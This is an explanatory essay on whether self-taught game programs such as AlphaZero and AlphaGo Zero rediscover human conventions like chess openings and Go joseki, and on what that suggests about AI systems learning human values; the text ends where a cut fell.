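# Does independent learning converge on human conventions, and what does that tell us about learned values?

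## What is a convention, and when is a learner independent of us?

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, where another regularity would have served about as well. Driving on the right is the stock example. Philosophers and economists have long studied how conventions arise and why they last, and machine learning has given them a new kind of evidence. Some programs learn a practice from the task and its feedback alone, without seeing any human examples, so researchers can compare their behavior with ours. Some of these independent learners have rediscovered practices that people took centuries to work out. Others have settled on habits that no human shares, or that a second copy of the same program cannot follow. This comparison is relevant to whether AI systems can learn human values, as many people hope, because it is not obvious whether a learner would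 find values on its own.

### Lewis's definition

The standard account comes from the American philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people do well by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Two drivers approaching each other face one when they choose which side of the road to drive on. Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention* that nothing in the world favours left or right, so each driver has only expectations about the other to go on. A payoff table shows the structure, with your payoff first in each cell and the other driver's second.

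| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep right and one of them switches to the left, that driver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is therefore a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Both keeping left is an equilibrium too. In symbols, where u₁ is the first player's payoff, a pair of strategies (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ and the corresponding condition holds for the second player.

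The table has one more equilibrium, which nobody would call a convention. If each driver tosses a fair coin, either side of the road gives you an average payoff of ½, so you gain nothing by changing, and half of all meetings end badly. Lewis needed something stricter than equilibrium. On the definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity R is a convention in a population facing a recurring situation when

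- everyone follows R;
- everyone expects the others to follow it;
- people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
- each person wants R to be universal, so long as all but one at most already follow it;
- some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same backing if people had been following that instead.

All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth condition goes beyond equilibrium, because a driver who keeps right also wants any remaining drivers to keep right. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary. For example, traffic keeps right in about 165 countries and territories and left in about 75, and Sweden changed from left to right on a single morning in September 1967. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention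 more briefly as the equilibrium that everyone expects when there are several possible ones.

Critics have disputed almost every clause of Lewis's definition. The dispute over common knowledge matters most for machines, since a game-playing program presumably has no beliefs about what others know. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language, yet their language is surely conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge locates the arbitrariness in the situation and its history, and the participants need not be aware of it. Lepore and Stone consider honeybees, which signal the direction of nectar with a dance that might have evolved differently. If the dance is hardwired, they point out, Lewis's account does not cover it, because the bees never learned one pattern where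 they could have learned another. A trained program does learn its pattern, and researchers already use Lewis's term for such cases. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), for example, studies human and AI players of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The loose definition at the start of this section keeps the core of Lewis's account but drops the common knowledge requirement.

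### Degrees of conventionality

Lewis's fifth condition requires an alternative, but some alternatives are better than others. Suppose the payoff were 50 if both keep right and still 1 if both keep left. Both outcomes would remain equilibria, but it would be odd to call a society's choice to keep right arbitrary. In *Measuring Conventionality* (2020), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor proposes measuring arbitrariness by how uncertain you would be, in advance, about which practice a group will end up with.

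O'Connor calculates probabilities using models in which people copy whoever is doing well. Suppose drivers earn 1 when both keep left, x when both keep right, and nothing when they mismatch. Let p be the share of the population keeping left. Someone who keeps left then earns p on average, and someone who keeps right earns x(1 − p), so keeping left spreads only if p is larger than x/(1 + x). With x = 1 the threshold is one half, so if every starting mix is equally likely, each convention wins half the time. With x = 50 the threshold is about 98 per cent, so keeping left wins from only about 2 per cent of starting points.

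O'Connor then combines the probabilities into one number using Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the unit is the bit. The even case gives exactly 1 bit, and the lopsided case gives about 0.14. A practice that is certain to emerge scores 0. The measure has no upper limit, because there is no limit to the number of possible practices. The word "fork" is more arbitrary than the side of the road we drive on, because many other sounds would have worked.

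The measure also works on records of what societies do. In a survey of 185 cultures, only men hunted large aquatic animals, so the choice of which sex does this work scores 0. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and leatherwork, which is men's work about as often as women's, scores 0.99. There are six possible basic orders of subject, verb and object, and a perfectly arbitrary choice among them would score 2.59 bits. The actual score across 402 languages is 1.57 bits, because the two most common orders account for 87 per cent of the sample.

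These numbers deserve some caution because they depend on how one divides up the options, as O'Connor stresses. Languages also descend from one another, so part of the regularity in word order may be inherited rather than caused by pressure from the task. Still, using the scale is better than asking whether a practice is useful or conventional, because most practices are some of each.

### Forced solutions, near-ties and arbitrary choices

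Three regions of the scale need names.

A **forced solution** is a practice that any good enough learner reaches because nothing else works as well for the task. *Convention for One* (2026) takes an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of convention. Children who copy a parent by slicing bread with a knife rather than a fork are not following a convention, since they keep the habit only because a knife works better. Children who had never seen bread cut would probably learn to use a knife on their own.

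A **near-tie** is a choice between options of almost equal value, so that small accidents decide which one people adopt. Keyboard layouts are an example. In 1873, the designers of QWERTY spread out letters that often follow each other so that the typebars would not jam. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) compared layouts in a computer simulation of expert typing. The Dvorak layout, designed to reduce finger movement, was the fastest, but by only about 5 per cent over QWERTY. Some alphabetical layouts came within 2 per cent of QWERTY, while others were quite slow. Typing speed therefore rules out some layouts but hardly separates the good ones.

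*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how an accident can permanently settle a near-tie. The economic historian Puffert sets out a simple version of the model in *Path Dependence*. Some buyers get a value of 10 from technique A and 8 from technique B, and the others get the reverse. Every ten earlier purchases of a technique add 1 to its value for everyone. At first people buy their favourite, so the lead depends on which buyers happen to arrive. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, and B never sells again. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that markets seldom get stuck with a bad technique in this way, because anyone who foresees a better outcome can profit by steering the market towards it. Their objection is fair against claims of large and lasting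 waste, but weaker against near-ties, where steering brings little profit.

An **arbitrary choice** is one where the options are equally good and all that matters is that people choose the same one. Which side of the road to drive on is close to a pure example, because swapping "left" and "right" throughout the payoff table changes nothing.

The same practice can be a convention or a forced solution, depending on how finely we describe it. Where traffic is heavy, drivers almost have to have a rule about which side of the road to use, but the side they pick is arbitrary. So when someone claims that a machine "found the human practice", we need to check whether it found only the need for a rule or also the particular side that people chose.

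### Networks, seeds and self-play

The obvious way to test whether a practice is forced is to rerun history and see if the practice reappears. We can't do this with typewriters, but we routinely do it with programs.

Most of the learners discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time to improve the outputs. AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human examples. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number forecasting the result. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with random parameters and gave the program no knowledge of the game except its rules. The program played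 both sides, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The rules determined whether each finished game scored −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusted the network so that its forecasts were closer to the actual results and it gave higher probabilities to the moves the search had favoured.

This is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as learning by interacting with copies or past versions of oneself. The copies may be opponents, as in chess, or partners. *Convention for One* argues that one person can have a convention, though philosophers have generally held that conventions need a group. In its example, Kate wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping over the bottle as a signal to her later self. The opposite code would have worked equally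 well. Similarly, a program that practises only with itself can develop a code that its copies read perfectly but that a stranger cannot understand.

A training run's random starting point is called its seed. Two runs that differ only in seed have the same task, design and amount of practice, so any lasting difference between them is due to chance. If twenty runs all arrive at one practice, it is probably forced, at least for learners of that design. If they arrive at different practices, the choice among them is a near-tie or arbitrary. A researcher with enough computing power can count how often each practice appears, whereas anthropologists have to estimate such frequencies from societies that have traded with and copied one another for millennia.

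### Grades of independence

Self-play from the rules alone is the clearest case of independence, but even there people invented the game, decided what counts as winning, and designed the network. Silver and colleagues remark that the type of network AlphaZero inherited suits Go, whose rules treat every part of the board alike, better than it suits chess. But AlphaZero learns without any human moves, and that is the independence that matters when asking whether it rediscovers them.

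A network that learns from photographs is less independent of us. Light and surfaces don't depend on who is looking, but people took the photographs, and they tend to choose subjects that interest them and center those subjects in the frame. If the training also uses labels such as "dog" or "teapot", the network learns human categories directly.

Language models are the least independent learners. They begin by learning to predict text, mostly written by people, that contains the practices in question and people's reasons for them. When a language model agrees with people, or two language models agree with each other, this text is a common cause that can explain the agreement even if the models discovered nothing for themselves. The agreement may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that the task or the world forced it.

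Human learners are often not independent of one another either. The Hanabi players whose games Fukushima and Puphal analysed come from a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so agreement among a thousand of them is closer to one observation than to a thousand.

### From practices to values

Value learning means getting an AI system to acquire human values from behaviour, text or feedback instead of from explicit rules. It is attractive because nobody has managed to write those rules down. Programmers also call AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result a "value", but that technical use has nothing to do with ethics.

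The phrase "learned values" can mean two things. A system may have a concept of what people value, so that it can tell which outcomes they would welcome and which they would resent. Or those judgements may motivate it, so that it tends to bring about the welcome outcomes and avoid the others. People can have one without much of the other. A good swindler knows what the victim holds dear and uses that knowledge to rob them. An infant who cries when another infant cries is moved by distress without having much of a concept of it. So evidence that a machine has the concept is not yet evidence about what it will do.

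If learners find human practices unaided, whether we should expect them to find human values too depends partly on what kind of practice values are, and philosophers disagree about that. David Hume traced property and promising to convention, and Gilbert Harman held that moral truths in general result from it. Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, finds serious difficulties with the usual ways of separating moral judgements from conventional ones, although most people feel that a judgement against cruelty differs in kind from one against bad table manners. If keeping promises is a forced solution to the problem of living among others, an independent learner that has to live among others may well arrive at it. If it is more like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, unaided learning won't reliably produce it. A machine could still learn it from people, much as a visitor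 to Japan learns to keep left. Finding that values are conventional would therefore weaken the hope that machines will discover them independently far more than the hope that machines can learn them from us.

Rediscovering conventions in chess also differs from learning values, because values are largely about which ends to have. People have already defined winning for a chess program, and whatever it rediscovers is a means to that end.

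## Did self-taught chess programs rediscover human chess?

Self-taught chess programs rediscovered much of human chess. Starting from random play, AlphaZero learned roughly the piece values that textbooks teach beginners, and opening moves that grandmasters favour. But separate training runs produced opposite answers to one famous opening question, and the finished program finds plans that world champions miss.

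Most of the evidence comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; revised journal version 2022), by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The team trained AlphaZero from several seeds, saved copies of the network during training and compared them with human play. AlphaZero suits this purpose because, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out, it never trained on human data, so any human concepts in its network cannot have come from that data.

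### How AlphaZero trains

In these runs, AlphaZero's search simulated 800 continuations before each move of a training game, mostly exploring moves that the network rated highly or that turned out well. The network then learned to match the search by reducing −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. Training also reduced the error in the network's prediction of the game's result. Because the search usually found better moves than the network alone, copying it made the network stronger, which improved the next search.

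Each run lasted a million training steps, and each step used 4,096 positions from recent games. The program switched to the latest network every 1,000 steps. To keep the games varied, it added random noise to the network's probabilities and picked the first thirty moves (counting both sides) by weighted random choice.

AlphaZero won a match in 2017 against Stockfish, one of the most powerful conventional engines, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* recounts. Earlier strong chess programs had all relied on rules of thumb specific to chess, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaZero had to learn each of its three games separately, and a network trained on shogi plays Go badly, so AlphaZero's knowledge of chess comes from playing chess.

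### Reading concepts off the network

To test for human concepts, McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. For example, "has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8's position evaluation, which covers things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for specific patterns such as forks, pins and isolated pawns.

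The team then tested whether a simple model, called a probe, could be trained to predict the concept from the network's internal activity. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. Each probe computed a weighted sum of a layer's activations, g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations and training determines the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to zero, so each probe could use only a small part of the layer. The team trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. AlphaZero's network stayed fixed while the probes trained, so it learned nothing from these positions.

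For concepts that take a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Simple probes are useful because a powerful one could compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. The team also ran the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training must have made the concept easier to read.

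Many concepts passed this test. For Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its other evaluations, r² rose above 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 steps. For many concepts, r² stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. A second run from a different seed gave very similar results, so chance had little effect on them.

The network had also learned to look ahead. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later layers. Other researchers have found learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines it in a network with a different internal design. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

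### The order of discovery

A concept might be readable in the network without affecting its judgements, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of the result from human concepts. They used the formula v̂ = tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of concept values and tanh keeps the answer between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The weights w show how strongly each concept is associated with a better forecast.

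"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" starts with the simplest concepts, the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Chess teachers usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. By about 128,000 training steps, the weight AlphaZero gave each piece had settled close to these values. The result was the same across three random seeds, which suggests that the relative values of the pieces largely follow from how they move and what counts as winning.

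When the team used broader concepts, material (the total worth of the pieces) mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps. Space (control of safe squares in the centre) matters from the start in the study's journal article but emerges late in the preprint, so its place in the sequence is uncertain.

AlphaZero began to play recognisable openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. In this period it adopted the two classic first moves for White, 1.e4 (moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward) and 1.d4 (the same move with the queen's pawn). Black has 20 possible replies to 1.e4, and the total probability the network gave to the four most familiar ones (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Refining the openings took hundreds of thousands of further steps.

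Kramnik described much the same sequence before seeing the other results, based on games between copies of AlphaZero saved at different stages of training. The copy from 16,000 steps evaluated the pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the copy from 32,000 steps. The copy from 64,000 steps then beat the 32,000-step copy 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, which Kramnik attributed mainly to better handling of king safety.

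Human beginners also learn about material first, and any learner plausibly would, because being a queen ahead helps even a weak player, while a safer king matters only if someone can mount an attack. Kramnik also thought that tactical skill (short sequences that win material) came before long-term positional skill. To check this, the team had later versions of AlphaZero play earlier ones from both kinds of opening. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by 365 Elo rating points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. The gap is small, and the team calls it circumstantial evidence. The exact timing of all these stages also depends on training settings, such as how often the program switches to a newer network.

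### The limits of probing

A successful probe shows a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself, and the probe would score well either way. Changing the concept and observing the effect could help distinguish the two, but chess concepts are hard to separate. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so changing one concept changes another.

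Another weakness is that the definitions come from Stockfish's programmers, who wrote down a simplified version of human chess knowledge. A grandmaster or a different engine would score some positions differently. In 12 of the test positions with the largest errors, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These positions were typically halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search automatically plays such exchanges out, so its scoring function can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network needs to account for what comes next. These errors therefore seem to reflect differences in the two programs' design more than differences in their chess knowledge.

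The probes barely detected some concepts. They did poorly, for instance, at counting the pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop, and a few concepts scored close to zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. This may reflect the method, because the board has many pawns and a probe restricted to a few activations cannot capture them all. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept.

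Finally, searching a network for a list of human concepts can reveal only the concepts on the list. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using any chess vocabulary. They could interpret some of these, such as one that tracked the opponent's possible diagonal moves, but most in the later layers remain unexplained. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also starts from a network's own features, which three chess players rated for consistency and complexity.

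### The first move

White has 20 legal first moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights. An untrained network gives them roughly equal probabilities, so the entropy of its choice is

H = −Σ (1/20) log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

After a million steps, three AlphaZero runs from different seeds ended with entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. An entropy of H bits is as uncertain as a choice among 2^H equally likely moves, so AlphaZero went from 20 moves to the equivalent of about seven or eight.

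Recorded human play, by contrast, became more varied over time. Games from before 1800 have an entropy of 0.33 bits, about what you would get if 94 per cent of them began with 1.e4 and the rest with a single alternative. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top-level play was 1.87 bits. That is equivalent to going from about 1.3 equally likely moves to 3.7.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
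| AlphaZero, three seeds | 4.32 bits | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits |

The different starting points explain at least part of the opposite trends, though McGrath and colleagues say the reason is unclear. AlphaZero began by giving every move an equal chance, so it learned largely by ruling moves out. We have no records of human beginners moving at random. The earliest recorded game dates from 1475, and its players presumably already had habits and favourite moves. The human data also cover a community of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history covers a single player from its first game. As the community grew and studied the game, it found that moves such as 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 were also good.

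The endpoints are not strictly comparable either. AlphaZero's figure describes the network's probabilities before any search, and those reflect training games with deliberately added noise and some random move selection. Every first move therefore keeps some probability, even if the program would never choose it in a serious game. The human figure counts moves that people actually played, and because it pools many players, it could be high even if each player always opened with the same move. The figures therefore don't show that AlphaZero favours twice as many first moves as grandmasters do. McGrath and colleagues also caution against reading too much into AlphaZero's late shift towards 1.d4.

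### The Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is a clearer example of what chance decides. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Both players advance their king's pawns, White attacks Black's pawn with a knight, Black defends it with a knight, and White's bishop attacks the defender. Black traditionally replies 3...a6, using a pawn to challenge the bishop. In the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, Black instead brings out the other knight and attacks White's pawn.

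Many experts now consider these two replies equally good, but they long thought the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik was the first to champion it at the top level, and it has since become very fashionable. McGrath and colleagues looked at the probabilities that four fully trained networks, each from a different seed, assigned to the two replies.

| Training run | Berlin (3...Nf6) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
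|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Seed 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Seed 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

All four networks give between 93 and 95 per cent of the probability to the two moves that human experts recommend for Black, the Berlin and 3...a6. But two networks put most of it on the Berlin and the other two put most of it on 3...a6. Averaging the four gives 49 per cent for the Berlin and 45 per cent for 3...a6, which wrongly suggests that each network splits its probability almost evenly between the two moves.

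Improving at chess rules out nearly all of Black's moves, and chance settles the choice between the last two, which are about equally good. Training probably magnifies the effect of chance. If one move gets slightly ahead, the search explores it more, so the network raises its probability and gets more practice at the positions that follow. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that the preference forms quickly and early. It also resembles Arthur's account of how one technology can shut out another that is about as good.

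Choosing the Berlin differs from driving on the right, however, because a player doesn't need to match anyone else. A player who chooses the Berlin does just as well if everyone else plays 3...a6, so the choice is not a convention in Lewis's sense.

Two of the four AlphaZero runs, each trained from a different seed, chose the Berlin, so the long human preference for 3...a6 probably owed a good deal to habit and to people not yet having worked out how to play the Berlin. If every run had chosen 3...a6, that preference would look like a sound judgement about chess. Four runs are too few to estimate how often AlphaZero would choose each move, but they show that it can choose either.

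### Ideas that people lacked

Several human concepts become harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers, where probe scores for threats and material fall after peaking early in the network. Either the network discards this information after using it, or it stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different grandmaster-level network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. This network is less independent than AlphaZero because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Its skill is also fairly narrow. Lomasov and colleagues note that it has an Elo rating of 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960,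 a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people lack and tried to teach these to grandmasters. They first compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activity varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The difference hints at ideas absent from human play, but AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network might respond to them in more varied ways even without such ideas.

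To find individual concepts, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights v and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. The concept is then something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its own plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

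This produced far too many candidates, so the team filtered them. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero. They trained the copy on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others, and it improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The weaker copy also had to pick the right move only seldom before training, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then the team kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the activity patterns of AlphaZero's games than from those of human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

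Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching study. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move.

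| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving about a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for those counts, so the result is less certain than it looks. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The team acknowledges this possibility but thinks players this experienced are less susceptible to it.

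One of the puzzles shows what kind of idea was new. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move that puts the bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero instead played 9.Bg5, provoking Black into attacking the bishop with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later White can come out better by giving up the queen, worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

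Grandmasters already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but they had not combined these ideas in this way. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that human players can exploit an opponent's limited strength, time and energy, while AlphaZero trains to play the best move. The grandmasters could appreciate many of AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, so they had probably missed these plans because of habits about which moves to consider.

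## Did self-taught Go programs rediscover joseki?

Over the centuries, Go players have named and published many of their habits about which moves to consider, including joseki, the standard sequences for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games, played several joseki within three days of starting from random moves, but it eventually preferred variations that professionals did not know. Other self-taught programs made some of the same choices. They also lost badly to weak opponents that aimed for one unusual shape, so a program can play expert moves without judging the board as an expert does.

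### How joseki resemble conventions

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Territory is easiest to secure in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose it, so games usually start there. A joseki is a sequence of moves in a corner that both players regard as a fair trade. Typically one player gets the corner and the other gets a strong position facing the centre.

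Go openings look conventional. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024. Allowing for the symmetry of the board, Black's first move and White's reply can be combined in about 16,000 ways, but only 256 of these occur in the records, and the eight most common cover 90 per cent of games. Players also copy one another. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, and it quickly disappeared from professional play.

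But like the Berlin defence in chess, a joseki is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a player doesn't need the opponent to follow it. If the joseki is the best play for both sides, an opponent who departs from it makes a mistake. Copying may explain how a joseki spreads, but the joseki is based on a judgement that neither player can do better in that corner, and that judgement may be wrong. A learner that has never seen a joseki can test the judgement independently.

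### Three days of self-play

The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play instead. It was given the rules, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. It learned from its own searches much as AlphaZero later did, running 1,600 simulations per move. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

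Silver and colleagues tracked the corner sequences in these games and recorded the hour when each of five joseki common in professional play first occurred. The five included the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. Random play would almost never produce a particular sequence of this length, so the network must have learned to favour the moves. Still, one appearance among millions of games is a weak test of rediscovery, and none of the five ever reached a frequency of 0.5 per cent.

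The sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often are better evidence of what it had settled on. After 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move, but after 47 hours it had switched to the 3-3 invasion, a joseki that professionals also play. In this joseki, one player has a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each of the two nearest edges, and the opponent plays diagonally underneath it, on the 3-3 point. The invader usually lives in the corner while the other player builds a wall outside. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation of this invasion and played it more often than the human one.

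The program's general style also went through recognisable stages. At three hours it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was balancing territory against influence over the centre and playing sensibly around groups in danger of capture. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. That is only partly right for joseki, because the program played some of the human sequences for a while and then abandoned them.

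*AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, on the Go website 361points, compares the finished program's published games with human practice. In one position, a player has a lone stone on the 4-4 point and the opponent has approached it from both sides. People have answered with the same wedging move since at least 1881, and professionals in China, Korea and Japan still played it in the years before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero never played it in the published games and usually attached a stone to one of the approaching stones instead. AlphaGo Master, a related program that used the same learning method but started from human games, usually made a solid connection. The choice looks like a near-tie, or at least one that depends on where training starts, much like the choice between two replies to the Ruy Lopez that divided AlphaZero's chess runs.

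361points also notes that AlphaGo chooses its moves by evaluating the whole board and has no concept of a local joseki. People probably need joseki partly because they can't evaluate the whole board at once. A learner that doesn't have that limitation may play many of the same moves without treating the corner as a separate problem.

### Ladders came late

AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a very different order from people, who often learn the ladder as their first tactic. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the defender has only one move that escapes, and the attacker has only one move that renews the threat. This repeats one step further along the diagonal each time. The defender escapes if the chase reaches a friendly stone, but loses all the chased stones if it reaches an enemy stone or the edge of the board. Once you have seen the step repeat, you can look along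 the diagonal to see how the chase will end.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, which surprised its makers. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that Facebook's open rebuild of the system also learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. Facebook AI (2019) tested the network on 100 ladder positions and concluded that it was probably learning by brute force, one length of ladder at a time, without generalising from individual examples. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, reads ladders well only because its developer, David Wu, wrote a separate routine for them.

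Ladders work the same way for everyone, so reading them correctly is about as close to a forced solution as Go offers. Yet programs that beat world champions learn to read them late and imperfectly, although people can learn in an afternoon.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate games from KGS, an online Go server. This network and the self-taught one differed in how well they predicted the moves and results of professional games.

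| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

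The numbers are also evidence of a great deal of agreement, because a player often has hundreds of legal moves and the self-taught network's first choice was the professional's move about half the time. Some of those moves must have been obvious, such as rescuing a large group from immediate capture, so the figure overstates how often the two agreed on a difficult choice. But the larger network, which trained for longer, agreed with professionals more than the smaller one did. If stronger play led steadily away from human play, we would expect it to agree less. The numbers also show a smaller error for the self-taught networks in predicting who won, although according to the article's text, the network trained on human games had the smaller error.

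### Which patterns lasted

The joseki timeline describes one training run, so on its own it can't show which patterns the game forces and which arose by chance. Open programs that use similar methods are a rough substitute for repeating the run with different random seeds. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* tracks corner patterns across about 110 successive versions of one such program, Leela Zero, up to March 2018.

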